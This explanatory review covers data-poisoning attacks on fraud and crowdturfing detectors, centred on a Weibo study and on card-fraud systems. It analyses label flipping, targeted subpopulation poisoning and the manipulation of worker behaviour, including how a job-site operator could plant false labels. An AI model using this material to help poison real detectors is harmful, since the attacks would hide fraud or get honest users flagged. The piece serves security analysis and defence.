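# Poisoning attacks on fraud and crowdturfing detectors

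## How fraud and crowdturfing detectors learn, and what poisoning does to them

Banks, online shops and social networks use machine learning to find fraudulent payments, paid fake accounts and dishonest reviews among many more genuine ones. These programs, called detectors or classifiers, learn their rules from past cases that someone has labeled fraudulent or legitimate. A poisoning attack alters those cases so that the detector learns something false. The attacker may want certain frauds to go undetected, or may want the detector to make so many mistakes that its owner stops relying on it.

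Crowdturfing means paying many people through a crowdsourcing site to post, follow, share or review deceptively. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Man vs. Machine* that the usual defences against automated accounts, such as CAPTCHA puzzles, do not stop paid human workers. Platforms therefore have to recognise these workers by their behaviour, which a detector can be trained to do.

### From records to a decision boundary

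A detector of this kind starts from records. In card fraud, each record is one payment, with its merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. The designers turn each record into a row of numbers called features. Some features come straight from the record. Others, called aggregated features, come from the customer's history, such as average weekly spending or the number of payments per day. Aggregated features matter because a payment of 900 may be routine for one customer and very odd for another.

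Each training record also carries a label, the mark that says whether it is fraudulent or legitimate. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that reproduces the labels with few errors. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the common form of this search as choosing the rule *f* that minimises

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*),

where *x* is a record's features, *y* its label, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, and ρ a measure of how complicated the rule is, with λ setting its weight. The sum runs over every training record, false ones included, and this is how a poisoned record pulls on the result. If one pictures the records as points in space, the finished rule draws a surface between the two groups, the decision boundary. New payments on one side of it raise an alert, and those on the other side pass.

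The boundary shifts as customers spend differently at Christmas and fraudsters change their methods, so a bank has to retrain its detector on recent data. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a working card system with five layers. The payment terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance. Hand-written rules then block obvious frauds. A second set of hand-written rules and a learned model both score the remaining payments, and investigators examine the most suspicious cases. Of the automatic layers, only the learned model takes its rule from labelled data, and investigators cannot correct it by hand as they can the written rules. The company can only retrain it, usually once, at the end of the day, which is when false records take effect.

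### Where the labels come from

Card companies label most payments genuine by default, because nobody has checked or disputed them. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and record whether each payment was genuine, but they have time for only a few cases a day. Other labels arrive late, when a cardholder finds an unfamiliar payment on a statement and disputes it. A successful dispute leads to a chargeback, the reversal of the payment. Once enough time has passed without a dispute (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention a month as an example), the company counts the remaining payments as genuine and adds them to the training set.

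A fraudster can therefore plant a false label without breaking into a database. If neither the detector nor the cardholder notices a fraud, the bank labels it as a legitimate payment. Getting a legitimate payment labeled as fraud is harder, because someone has to dispute an honest purchase or mislead an investigator by phone. An employee or intruder with access to the stored data could change labels in both directions and in bulk. Researchers call this label flipping when the attacker changes only the labels.

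Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend training one classifier on the investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores. They designed this to improve detection, since the investigators' few fresh labels would otherwise have little influence among the millions of default ones. But a payment triggers an alert only if its average score is close to one, which requires a high score from both classifiers. An attacker who corrupts only the delayed labels may therefore still be able to suppress an alert.

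For crowdturfing, the fraud labels come from the records of the sites where the work is arranged. Two large Chinese job sites, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, left their records public to recruit new workers, and these records listed the social media accounts that had carried out each job. Wang and colleagues used them to label accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging network, counting any account that had done at least one job as a paid worker. No comparable list of honest users existed, so they used accounts with verified owners and a broader group of active accounts from which they had removed the known workers. They concede that the broader group may still contain some bad accounts.

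The operators of the job sites have unusual power over the detector because they control the records from which its labels come. An operator who listed ordinary accounts as workers would put false records directly into the detector's fraud group. Operators also earn money from the campaigns, and their rules and page design can influence how thousands of workers behave. An individual worker can do little more than disguise a single account.

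Research on fake reviews often takes its labels from a platform's own filter, counting hidden reviews as fake and displayed reviews as genuine. Here too, a fake review that the filter misses is labeled genuine, and a detector trained on these labels learns the filter's mistakes.

Which attacks are possible depends on how much control the attacker has over the labels. Barreno and colleagues note that careful hand labelling can sometimes justify assuming that the attacker does not control them. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker inserts records but does not control their labels. Unnoticed card fraud is a middle case, because the fraudster does not write the label but can predict it quite well.

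### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked with more than 75 million online card payments from European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is nearly worthless as a measure here, because a program that never raised an alert would be correct on about 99.8% of those payments and catch no fraud.

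Two other figures describe a detector better. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags as fraud, and the false negative rate is the share of frauds that it misses. Suppose a bank processes a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20%. The detector catches 1,600 frauds, misses 400, and flags 9,980 legitimate payments. Its accuracy is just under 99%, which is lower than that of the program that does nothing. If an attack then doubles the false negative rate to 40%, another 400 frauds get through, but accuracy falls by only 0.04 of a percentage point, so anyone watching accuracy alone would miss the attack.

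The example also has about six false alarms for each fraud caught, which is a serious problem when someone has to phone every customer. For this reason, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to measure the share of compromised cards among the *k* cards that investigators have time to check in a day. If they check 100 cards and find 40 compromised, the card precision is 0.4. If only 50 compromised cards existed that day, the best possible score was 0.5, and dividing by it gives a normalised score of 0.8. An attack can lower a bank's score without hiding any fraud, by filling the queue with honest customers.

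### A detector with one feature

A detector whose only feature is the payment amount is enough to show the mechanism. It learns from 100 legitimate payments with a mean of 100 and 100 fraudulent ones with a mean of 900. It sets its threshold midway between the two means, at 500, and flags any payment above it.

Suppose an attacker adds 25 frauds of 450 each, all labelled legitimate. The mean of the legitimate group rises to (100 × 100 + 25 × 450) / 125 = 170, and the threshold moves to (170 + 900) / 2 = 535. The detector now misses frauds between 500 and 535 that it used to stop, so its false negative rate goes up.

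Each of those 25 payments was below the old threshold. Sending one through is an evasion attack, which leaves the trained model unchanged and shapes an input so that the model misjudges it. Poisoning begins only when the payments enter the training set with the wrong label and the bank retrains. The attacker could then send another 25 frauds, of 530 each, which would pass the new, higher threshold and, once in the training data, raise it to 565. Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks Against Machine Learning*, describe a similarly gradual "boiling frog" attack on network monitoring, in which the attacker increases the amount of false data over several weeks.

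Suppose instead that the attacker adds 25 normal payments of 100 each, labelled as fraud. The mean of the fraud group drops to (100 × 900 + 25 × 100) / 125 = 740, and the threshold drops to 420. Honest customers who spend between 420 and 500 now trigger alerts. The false positive rate rises, though no additional fraud gets through.

The second attack moves the threshold more than twice as far with the same number of records. In general, adding *m* false records of value *v* to a group of *n* records with mean μ shifts the threshold by

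½ × *m*/(*n* + *m*) × (*v* − μ).

In both attacks, this is a tenth of the distance between the false records and the mean of the group they join. That distance is 350 in one attack and 800 in the other.

The formula also shows how the rarity of fraud affects the attacker's options. If the two equal groups are replaced with 99,800 legitimate payments and 200 frauds with the same means, the 25 disguised frauds move the threshold by less than 0.05, while the 25 honest payments labelled as fraud still lower it by 44. In card data, then, the false labels that are easiest to plant each have very little effect, because they fall in the much larger legitimate group. Common remedies for imbalance do not change this. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues build their detector from groups of 100 decision trees, and train each tree on all the frauds in its data but only a random sample of the legitimate payments.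 A false record among the frauds would therefore be used to train every tree in a group, while one among the legitimate payments would be used to train only some.

This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real detectors use dozens of features and their boundaries can curve. A cluster of false records may change how the detector classifies payments that closely resemble them while barely moving the rest of the boundary. An attacker who targets only those payments may therefore need far fewer records than the averages suggest.

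Barreno and colleagues recount a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that an attacker who freely controls a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). A card fraud detector must make errors on fewer than 0.2% of payments to beat a program that never raises an alert, and by this bound an attacker who controls just under 0.2% of the training data could prevent that. However, the result concerns the worst case, and not every learning system fits its assumptions. The attacker would also need about 150,000 false records to make up 0.2% of a training set of 75 million payments.

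### Goals, knowledge and the older vocabulary

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three independent scales, and most later classifications build on theirs. Each scale has two options, which gives eight kinds of attack. The first scale, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished model without affecting its training. The second, type of harm, separates integrity attacks, which get hostile input through as false negatives, from availability attacks, which stop legitimate use, usually through false positives. The third, specificity, separates targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, from indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs.

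Their examples come from spam filters. Before a campaign, a spammer can send harmless messages containing the words the campaign will use, so that the filter learns to treat those words as innocent. This is a causative integrity attack, as is adding disguised frauds to the one-feature detector's training data. A saboteur can mix everyday words into obvious spam until the filter starts to block ordinary mail. This is a causative availability attack, as is labelling honest payments as fraud.

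For fraud detectors, a simpler division by goal is usually enough. An attacker with a targeted goal wants the detector to make particular errors, such as classifying frauds against chosen victims as legitimate. An attacker with a reliability goal wants it to make so many errors that nobody can depend on it. The table lists these terms alongside those of three classifications.

| Term | Barreno and colleagues | Pitropakis and colleagues | NIST |
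|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning attack | Causative | Poisoning | Training-time attack |
| Evasion attack | Exploratory | Evasion | Deployment-time attack |
| Targeted goal | Targeted, mostly integrity | Targeted | Integrity violation |
| Reliability goal | Indiscriminate, mostly availability | Indiscriminate | Availability breakdown |

Not every attack is clearly either an availability attack or a targeted one. Barreno and colleagues mention an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block the customers of a rival's web shop. This is an availability attack because the harm comes from false positives, but its goal is targeted because the merchant wants particular errors. A fraudster who wants many frauds to get through, but does not mind which ones, fits neither category neatly. It helps to check which error rate an attack raises as well as what its inventors called it.

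NIST lists the backdoor as a separate kind of integrity attack. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, and any later record that carries the pattern passes as legitimate. The attacker must control both some of the training data and the later input, whereas other poisoning attacks require control over only the training data.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector's features, algorithm, parameters and training data. A gray-box attacker knows some of this, and a black-box attacker knows none of it but may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outcome. Pitropakis and colleagues classify this knowledge only by whether the attacker knows the true labels and the learning algorithm, and a white-box attacker knows both. According to NIST, white-box tests mainly measure the worst case, and black-box attacks are the most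 practical.

An attacker without full knowledge of the detector can train an imitation of it, called a surrogate model, and test frauds on it in advance. Aggregated features make this hard in payment fraud. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, give the example of a feature that counts recent frauds at a payment terminal, which customers and fraudsters generally cannot find out.

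The 2019 survey by Pitropakis and colleagues covers 66 papers but has no category for fraud detection, which suggests how little of this work had dealt with fraud. It lists the crowdturfing study under intrusion detection, as white-box poisoning that is both targeted (when the attacker injects carefully chosen records) and indiscriminate (when the attacker adds random normal accounts to the group of paid workers). The entry is not very reliable. It lists the detectors under clustering, which groups records without labels, although they were classifiers trained on labelled accounts. The survey's summary table also doesn't mark the study as covering evasion, although the study tested evasion at length.

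Two of the surveyed papers study card fraud, but both concern evasion, and no paper in the survey poisons a payment detector. Zeager and colleagues model a game in which a fraudster picks the best way to disguise payments and the card company retrains its classifier in each round. Zhou and colleagues compare attackers who can change a fraud's features freely with attackers who can change them only within limits, because a heavily disguised fraud may no longer be worth committing.

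Lunghi and colleagues argue for concentrating on evasion because outsiders generally cannot access a bank's training set. They add that even a large group of fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough payments to matter among the enormous number a bank processes daily. Their point about volume agrees with the arithmetic above. Their point about access is weaker, since default labelling puts unnoticed frauds into the training set without any break-in. They also acknowledge that a detector that retrains often may give the newest data disproportionate weight, which might let an attacker succeed with fewer payments. They did not test this, but a study of bank transfers has tested poisoning by exactly this route.

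## False records in the training data of a Weibo crowdturfing detector

In 2014, Wang and colleagues published the first study to test attacks on machine-learning detectors of crowdturfing. They trained detectors on Weibo accounts, then added false accounts to the training data and measured how many more mistakes the detectors made. They assumed that the attacker operated a job site whose public records supplied the labels.

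### The job sites and the accounts

ZhuBaJie opened in 2006 as a general marketplace for freelance work such as design and programming, but its "Internet Marketing" section carried only crowdturfing. SanDaHa, which opened in 2010, was entirely for crowdturfing. *Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) reports that on both sites, a customer paid for a campaign, which the site divided into small tasks, such as posting one message. Workers picked tasks and submitted a link or screenshot as evidence. If the customer accepted the evidence, the site paid the worker and kept 20% of the customer's money as a fee. A microblog task on ZhuBaJie paid about 18 US cents. By September 2011, ZhuBaJie's history listed 169,000 workers, compared with 11,000 on SanDaHa.

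To build the detector, Wang and colleagues examined the records of 20,416 campaigns aimed at Weibo, which contained about a million tasks. Most tasks asked workers to follow a customer's account or pass on an advertising message. The records named 34,505 Weibo accounts. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of them, so the researchers could download profiles and the latest 2,000 tweets only for the other 28,947. The detector therefore learned only from workers whose accounts Weibo had not blocked.

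The researchers looked for ordinary users by starting from 100 random accounts and following social links outward until they had 723,000. They drew two comparison groups from these, 71,890 verified accounts and 371,588 active ones with at least 50 followers and 10 tweets. Workers were harder to distinguish from the active accounts than from the verified ones, many of which belonged to public figures. All results below use the active group.

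### Features, classifiers and clean results

The researchers described each account with 35 features in five groups.

| Group | Features | What they measure | How workers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 9 | Followers, accounts followed, tweets per day, links and mentions | Very little |
| Interaction | 8 | Comments and retweets, and how many people exchange them with the user | For 80% of workers, fewer than a fifth of their tweets drew comments; 70% of ordinary users did better than that |
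| Tweeting client | 5 | Share of tweets sent from browsers, phones, automated tools, share buttons and other sources | 10% of tweets came from phones, against 36–46% for ordinary users |
| Burstiness | 12 | Size and number of runs of tweets sent close together | More and longer runs with under a minute between tweets |
| Regularity | 1 | Entropy, or unpredictability, of the gaps between tweets | More regular timing |

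The profile features worked less well than expected because workers maintained plausible accounts. More than three quarters of these accounts had been active for at least a year, and most had more followers than accounts they followed. Workers also used automated tools to post harmless tweets on popular topics to hide the paid ones. They could still be detected because they logged on to do a job and rarely talked to anyone.

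The researchers trained six classifiers, but left the two weakest, both simple Bayesian models, out of most later tests. Another, J48, is a decision tree, which checks one feature of an account at a time until it reaches a "leaf" that gives the account's class. The random forest takes a vote among 20 such trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. The last two are support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. A kernel function allows that boundary to curve, and one SVM used a radial kernel while the other used a polynomial one.

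The table gives the error rates before any attack. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the tests used equal numbers of workers and ordinary users.

| Classifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.2% | 3.4% | 95.2% |
| J48 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 93.3% |
| Radial SVM | 7.7% | 10.1% | 91.1% |
| Polynomial SVM | 7.9% | 12.1% | 90.0% |

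The study's headline accuracy of 95% applies only to the random forest. The forest was about 99% accurate on "professional" workers, those with more than 100 completed tasks, with a false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 1.1%. These professionals made up 8.9% of the workers and did 90% of the work.

Wang and colleagues tried test sets with up to ten ordinary accounts per professional worker, and accuracy stayed above 98%. Workers are much rarer on Weibo, which had more than 500 million users. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a professional, the forest would catch 989 of the 1,000 professionals in every million accounts but also flag about 12,000 honest users. Each additional percentage point in the false positive rate would add about 10,000 more. An attacker who can raise that rate by even a few points could make such a detector very expensive to run.

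### How the operator of a job site gets into the training data

The operator can poison the detector by adding ordinary accounts to the site's records of workers. Other detectors share this weakness. The thesis *Combating Crowdsourced Manipulation of Social Media* also linked workers on job sites to their social media accounts and used the linked accounts to build its models.

The operator can add random accounts without knowing anything about the detector, and needs only a good guess at one of its 35 features to choose accounts by that feature. The white-box label in the survey by Pitropakis and colleagues therefore overstates the knowledge these injections require.

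Operators also have reasons to limit the number of false entries. Wang and colleagues point out that these entries make it harder for a site's own customers to find qualified workers, and that a platform can dilute them by collecting records from several sites. The researchers therefore limited the attack to at most one false account per real worker. In this case, though, combining sites would have diluted the false entries very little, because one operator controlled nearly all the relevant records. In the 2011 histories, ZhuBaJie had run 4,061 microblog campaigns and SanDaHa 93.

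The sites could also hide their records, and they had begun to do so. In 2013, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in a short paper, *Characterizing and Detecting Malicious Crowdsourcing*, that several sites now showed the details of some jobs only to workers who accepted them. By late that year, ZhuBaJie showed its transaction records only to verified, active members. A platform such as Weibo can get around this by posting jobs as a customer and noting which accounts carry them out. These labels should also be harder to falsify, because an ordinary account that an operator had falsely listed as a worker would not have posted the customer's message. However, the platform has to pay for spam on its own network.

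### Random ordinary users in the turfing class

In the simplest attack, Wang and colleagues mixed random active accounts into the turfing class, the training accounts labelled as paid workers. The turfing and normal classes always held 14,000 accounts each. The researchers varied the ratio of false accounts to real workers from 0.01 (about 140 false accounts) to nearly 1. A ratio of 0.1 means about 1,270 false accounts, and a ratio of 1 means 7,000, a quarter of all the training data. They repeated each test ten times with different accounts and measured errors on 28,000 other accounts whose labels they had not changed.

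False positive rates rose for all four classifiers. As the ratio approached 1, the polynomial SVM's rate rose by less than 5 percentage points, while the rates of the random forest and J48 each rose by more than 10. Added to the rates on clean training data, these increases would leave the random forest wrongly flagging more than 16% of ordinary users and the polynomial SVM fewer than 13%, although the forest had the lower rate on clean data. False negative rates rose by less than 2 points.

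The forest may still have made fewer mistakes in total. If its false positive rate rose by only slightly more than 10 points, it was wrong on about 10% of the test accounts. The polynomial SVM, which missed 12% of workers before the attack, was wrong on up to 13%. On a real network, nearly everyone is an ordinary user, so the total would depend mostly on false positives and the SVM would make fewer mistakes.

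These increases are modest for so much false data, probably because most ordinary accounts in the training data still have the correct label. At a ratio of 1, 14,000 are labeled correctly and 7,000 incorrectly. In any large group of similar ordinary accounts, about two thirds have the correct label, so a classifier that goes by the majority gets the group right. It can go wrong when it relies on very few records. False labels outnumber correct ones 26% of the time among three ordinary accounts picked at random, but only about 3% of the time among 31.

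J48 could classify an account based on as few as two training accounts, though it also prunes branches that seem to add little. An SVM fits one boundary to all the data, so a few wrong labels in one region do not move it much. This would explain why the false records damaged the trees more.

J48's results also varied widely between repeats, depending on which accounts the researchers injected. Single decision trees are known for this instability. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) explains that changes in the labels can reorganise a tree's whole structure as well as shift individual predictions. It also cites theory showing that the usual method of splitting a tree withstands label errors when there is plenty of data and the errors are equally likely in both directions. In the Weibo attack, however, all the errors labelled ordinary users as workers.

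The turfing class stayed at 14,000 accounts, so each false account replaced a real worker, and at a ratio of 1 the detector had half as many genuine examples to learn from. An operator who added names to the records, by contrast, would leave the genuine ones in place. The small change in false negatives suggests that losing genuine examples mattered little, but the experiment does not separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the poison.

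### Ordinary users chosen by one feature

Wang and colleagues then tested a targeted version of the attack. They again put ordinary users into the turfing class, but in one test they chose only accounts with comments on more than half of their tweets, and in another only accounts with fewer than 150 followers. A detector trained with the first group learns that drawing many comments can be a sign of a paid worker, which is the reverse of the truth.

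False positives rose more than with random accounts, in the worst case by more than 20 points. The SVMs were again more robust than the trees, and J48 was again unstable.

Random poison cannot outnumber the correct labels at the ratios tested, because 7,000 false accounts are spread among 14,000 genuine ones. Chosen accounts, by contrast, all fall in the same group. If a fifth of ordinary users drew comments on more than half of their tweets, the normal class would contain 2,800 such users. The false accounts would match that number at a ratio of 0.25 and outnumber it by 2.5 to one at a ratio of 1. A classifier that followed the majority would then flag the entire group, adding 20 percentage points to its false positive rate. The one-fifth figure is invented, but the result is the same for any group that makes up less than half of the ordinary users.

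The study reports false positives for all ordinary users together, so it shows that errors increased but not how many fell on the chosen group, which is what a targeted attacker would care about. Researchers now call an attack on a chosen group subpopulation poisoning. *Fragile Giants* (2024) argues that larger models are more vulnerable to it because they memorise small and unusual groups, so what they learn about a group depends mostly on that group's records.

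A job site would benefit from this attack only indirectly. Its workers remain about as easy to catch as before, but a platform that keeps suspending users whose tweets get many comments drives away some of its liveliest members, and it may decide to use the detector less.

### Workers in the normal class

In the opposite attack, worker accounts enter the training data labelled as ordinary users. The detector learns to treat some signs of paid work as normal and misses more workers. False negatives rose for all four classifiers as the ratio of false to genuine accounts increased, and the random forest ended with the lowest rate.

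That ranking partly reflects how the classifiers performed before the attack. The forest initially missed 3.4% of workers and the polynomial SVM 12.1%, so the forest's miss rate could have risen by several percentage points more than the SVM's and the forest would still have ranked first. The study compares the final rates but does not report which classifier worsened the most.

Wang and colleagues doubt that a job site could carry out this attack, because the platform picks its ordinary users from an enormous population. To reach a ratio of just 0.1 among the 371,588 active accounts, an operator would have to insert about 37,000 workers, more than had appeared in the two sites' records in three years. Deleting workers from the records so that the platform might mistake them for ordinary users would achieve even less. If all 34,505 known workers were deleted and the platform drew 14,000 accounts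 at random from 500 million, it would pick one of them on average. Excluding dormant accounts would raise that number somewhat, but it would still be tiny.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat this experiment mainly as a test of how classifiers cope with careless labelling.

The operator of a job site can therefore feasibly make the detector raise false alarms about honest users, but cannot feasibly make it miss the site's workers. In card fraud, the easiest false labels to plant are instead the ones that hide fraud.

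### What the platform would notice

The researchers tested every poisoned detector on correctly labelled accounts, which is the right way to measure the damage. A platform under attack has no such accounts, so it would set aside part of its own records for testing, and those would contain the same false labels.

At a ratio of 1, half of the supposed workers in that test set would be ordinary users. The poisoned forest would correctly pass about 84% of them, but the platform would count each one as a missed worker. It would measure a false negative rate of about 44%, although the true rate had hardly changed. Even at a ratio of 0.1, the measured rate would be about 12%, more than three times the rate without poisoning. The heavy poisoning behind the study's largest numbers would therefore be hard to overlook, though a platform might well conclude that workers had changed their habits and make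 the detector stricter, which would flag still more honest users.

If workers are hidden among the accounts labeled normal, each one the detector catches would look like a false alarm, and the platform might loosen the detector in response.

### Does a closer fit make a detector easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues argue that the more accurately a single model fits its data, the more an attacker can damage it. They support this with two comparisons from their poisoning experiments. J48 was more accurate than the SVMs, but false accounts in the turfing class degraded its performance more. The detectors trained only on professional workers were the most accurate of all, but they had larger relative increases in error than those trained on all workers.

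The comparison with professionals depends heavily on measuring the increase in false positives relative to the starting rate. A false positive rate of 1.2% triples if it rises by 2.4 percentage points, whereas a rate of 6.2% must rise by 12.4 points to triple. Any detector that starts with very few errors will therefore look fragile on this measure. A platform that has to deal with the wrongly flagged users would care more about the increase in percentage points.

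Comparing J48 with the SVMs doesn't isolate the effect of how closely a model fits its data, because a tree and an SVM differ in many other ways. A cleaner test varies only the complexity of the rule that a single algorithm may learn. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) did this with SVMs and with logistic and ridge classifiers, which draw straight boundaries, and found the more complex versions easier to poison. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also found simpler models harder to backdoor.

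There is also some theory in favour of the claim. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear and logistic regression, which give each feature a weight and add up the results. Hoang showed, under idealised assumptions about the data, that poisoners can make such a model learn anything they like if it has at least

169 × *H*² / *P*²

parameters, where *H* is the number of honest training records and *P* the number of poisoned ones. This holds even if the defender combines the records by a method designed to resist outliers. At the heaviest poisoning in the Weibo study, *H* would be 21,000 and *P* 7,000, so the threshold would be 1,521 parameters. A linear model with 35 features has about 36 and falls far short of it. The formula gives a condition under which an attack is sure to work, so falling short of it does not make a model safe. But it does show how each added parameter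 lowers the share of poison that an attacker needs.

All of this evidence is about complexity, and a more complex model is not always more accurate. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) flipped labels at random in two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The classifier that was most accurate on clean data, a random forest, was also harmed least. The least accurate, a linear SVM, lost several points on both sets. A platform that gave up accuracy to gain robustness could easily end up with neither. The claim holds up fairly well for simpler and more complex versions of one algorithm, but it is a poor guide to choosing between algorithms.

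### Are random forests an exception?

Wang and colleagues make one exception to their rule for random forests, which they say often combine high accuracy with robustness, possibly because different trees can model different kinds of worker. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Combating Attacks and Abuse in Large Online Communities* (2016), repeats the experiments and the exception unchanged.

The study's own results for the turfing class contradict the exception for forests. The forest was the most accurate of the four classifiers, and its false positive rate rose at least twice as much as the polynomial SVM's, as the general rule predicts. The support for the exception comes from the results for the normal class, where the forest's lead may partly reflect its higher accuracy before the poisoning, and from some of the study's evasion tests. A job site could hardly carry out the kind of injection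 that produced those normal-class results.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on the robustness of random forests. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, cite earlier findings that forests resist poisoning better than other models, but show that random label flips can still seriously harm them. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, compared ten models on malware and judged random forest the least robust.

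| Study | Data | False labels in training | Random forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Weibo accounts, 2 classes | Up to 25%, all in the turfing class | False positives up more than 10 points | Polynomial: up less than 5 points |
| Anisetti and colleagues | Android apps, 2 classes | 25%, random | Accuracy down 11.1 points | Not compared |
| Bhargava and Stamp | Malware, 7 families | 60%, random | Steady, almost linear decline | Almost unchanged |
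| Khan and Abusager | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 20%, random | Accuracy down 0.75 points | Linear: down 5 points |

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of classes. With seven families of malware and 60% of the labels flipped at random, 40% of the records in a family still carry the correct name, and the rest are split among six wrong ones, so the correct name is still by far the most common. A detector that only separates fraud from non-fraud has just one wrong label for each record, so wrong labels outnumber correct ones once more than 50% are flipped. The SVM's strong resistance in the malware test is therefore weak evidence of how much poison a fraud detector could tolerate.

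The type of SVM probably also matters. Both SVMs in the Weibo study used kernels, whereas Khan and Abusager used a linear one. *TabPFN* (2025), a study of a newer classifier for tabular data, cites a proof by Cannings, Fan and Samworth that SVMs with kernels can withstand label noise.

The forest's settings may partly explain its poor performance on Weibo. Forests handle noise well partly because each tree uses a random selection of features, so the trees make different mistakes and outvote one another. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) reports simulations by Mentch and Zhou in which forests that choose features at random did better on noisy data than collections of trees that differ only in their training samples. The Weibo forest had 20 trees and let them use 30 of the 35 features. Its trees were probably more alike than usual, and a false pattern that caused errors in one would have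 caused errors in many. Wang and colleagues had chosen these settings because they gave accurate results on clean data.

Dividing the training data among several models can also reduce the damage. Anisetti and colleagues split theirs among 21 random forests and combined the forests' predictions by vote. With 35% of the labels in the Android data flipped, accuracy fell by 22.6 points for a single forest and by 0.9 points for the group of 21. Without an attack, the group was 1.7 points less accurate than the single forest.

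Each of these experiments chose its false records at random or by a simple rule, so none tried to do a forest as much harm as possible. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) introduced the first white-box poisoning attack designed for trees, a decade after the Weibo study. The attack estimates the damage from flipping individual labels, flips a harmful one, and repeats the process. It saves time by regrowing only the part of the tree that a flip affects, usually a small branch near the bottom, where few records decide each question. It also works on forests. It outperformed earlier methods in damage, speed or both, and two standard defences reduced its effect but did not stop it. An operator who knew the platform's detector and training data could therefore probably do more harm with the same number of false accounts than the Weibo experiments recorded.

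## Crowdturfing sites that change how their workers behave

Listing honest users as workers makes a detector flag more innocent people, but it still catches workers about as often as before. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a second kind of poisoning, which changes the workers' behaviour and leaves every label correct. A crowdturfing site sets rules that make all its workers use their Weibo accounts more like ordinary people do. The platform then trains its detector on workers and ordinary users who have become harder to tell apart.

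A site could, for example, make workers wait between tasks so that their tweets no longer come in bursts, or turn away accounts with suspicious profiles. Some organisers on Weibo have at least this much control over their workers. *Sentiment Analysis for Troll Detection on Weibo* (2021) describes paid posters whose managers decide what, when and where they post.

### Why copying the typical user is not enough

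A single worker can try to evade an already trained detector by shifting their behavior to the middle of the normal range. This doesn't work when a whole site tells its workers to do it, because the platform will retrain its detector on the workers who comply.

Suppose the share of tweets that ordinary users send by phone ranges from 0% to 100%, with a median of 40%, and a site makes every worker send exactly 40% by phone. If 2% of ordinary users fall within one percentage point of 40%, a training set with 14,000 accounts in each class has 280 ordinary users and all 14,000 workers in that band. A retrained decision tree could flag everyone in the band. It would catch every worker and wrongly flag only 2% of ordinary users, a better result than any of the Weibo detectors had before the attack.

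The workers therefore have to copy the whole distribution, with the same share of accounts at 0%, 10% or 90% as among ordinary users. Phone use then doesn't help to distinguish workers from ordinary users. Wang and colleagues simulated this by editing the workers' features in their dataset. They edited the test accounts as well as the training accounts, since a site's rules would apply to all its workers. They also changed all the features in a group together, because changing one often affects the others.

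Workers who match ordinary users on each feature separately can still have unusual combinations of features. If a site assigned levels of phone use at random, some accounts would combine heavy phone use with habits that few phone users have, and a classifier that uses several features together could detect this.

### How much the detectors lost

The effects were small. When the researchers altered one group of features at a time, the largest effect came from matching the workers' comments and retweets to those of ordinary users, which raised the error rate of J48, the single decision tree, by about 4 percentage points. By contrast, injecting carefully chosen honest users had raised false positives by more than 20 points.

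The researchers then combined the three groups they judged easiest for a site to change. Each cell gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate.

| Classifier | Nothing altered | Client and burstiness | Burstiness and regularity | Client and regularity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.2%, 3.4% | 5.7%, 4.4% | 6.5%, 3.9% | 6.4%, 4.5% | 5.8%, 4.2% |
| J48 | 6.7%, 6.8% | 7.9%, 8.7% | 7.1%, 7.8% | 7.9%, 8.2% | 8.3%, 8.5% |
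| Radial SVM | 7.7%, 10.1% | 8.7%, 12.2% | 8.7%, 12.5% | 7.5%, 11.8% | 8.6%, 13.2% |
| Polynomial SVM | 7.9%, 12.1% | 8.0%, 14.0% | 7.3%, 13.1% | 6.3%, 13.8% | 7.7%, 15.2% |

Together, the three groups contain 18 of the 35 features. With all 18 altered, the random forest missed only eight more workers in every 1,000, and it flagged slightly fewer honest users than before. Of the remaining features, those based on comments and retweets probably contributed most to detection, since the profile features had never separated workers from honest users well.

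Wang and colleagues say these tests again show that more accurate single models are less robust. The 4-point result for J48 fits that claim, but the table gives the claim little support. J48 was initially more accurate than either SVM, yet its false negative rate rose by 1.7 points while theirs rose by 3.1. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For instance, the forest made slightly more errors with two groups altered than with all three.

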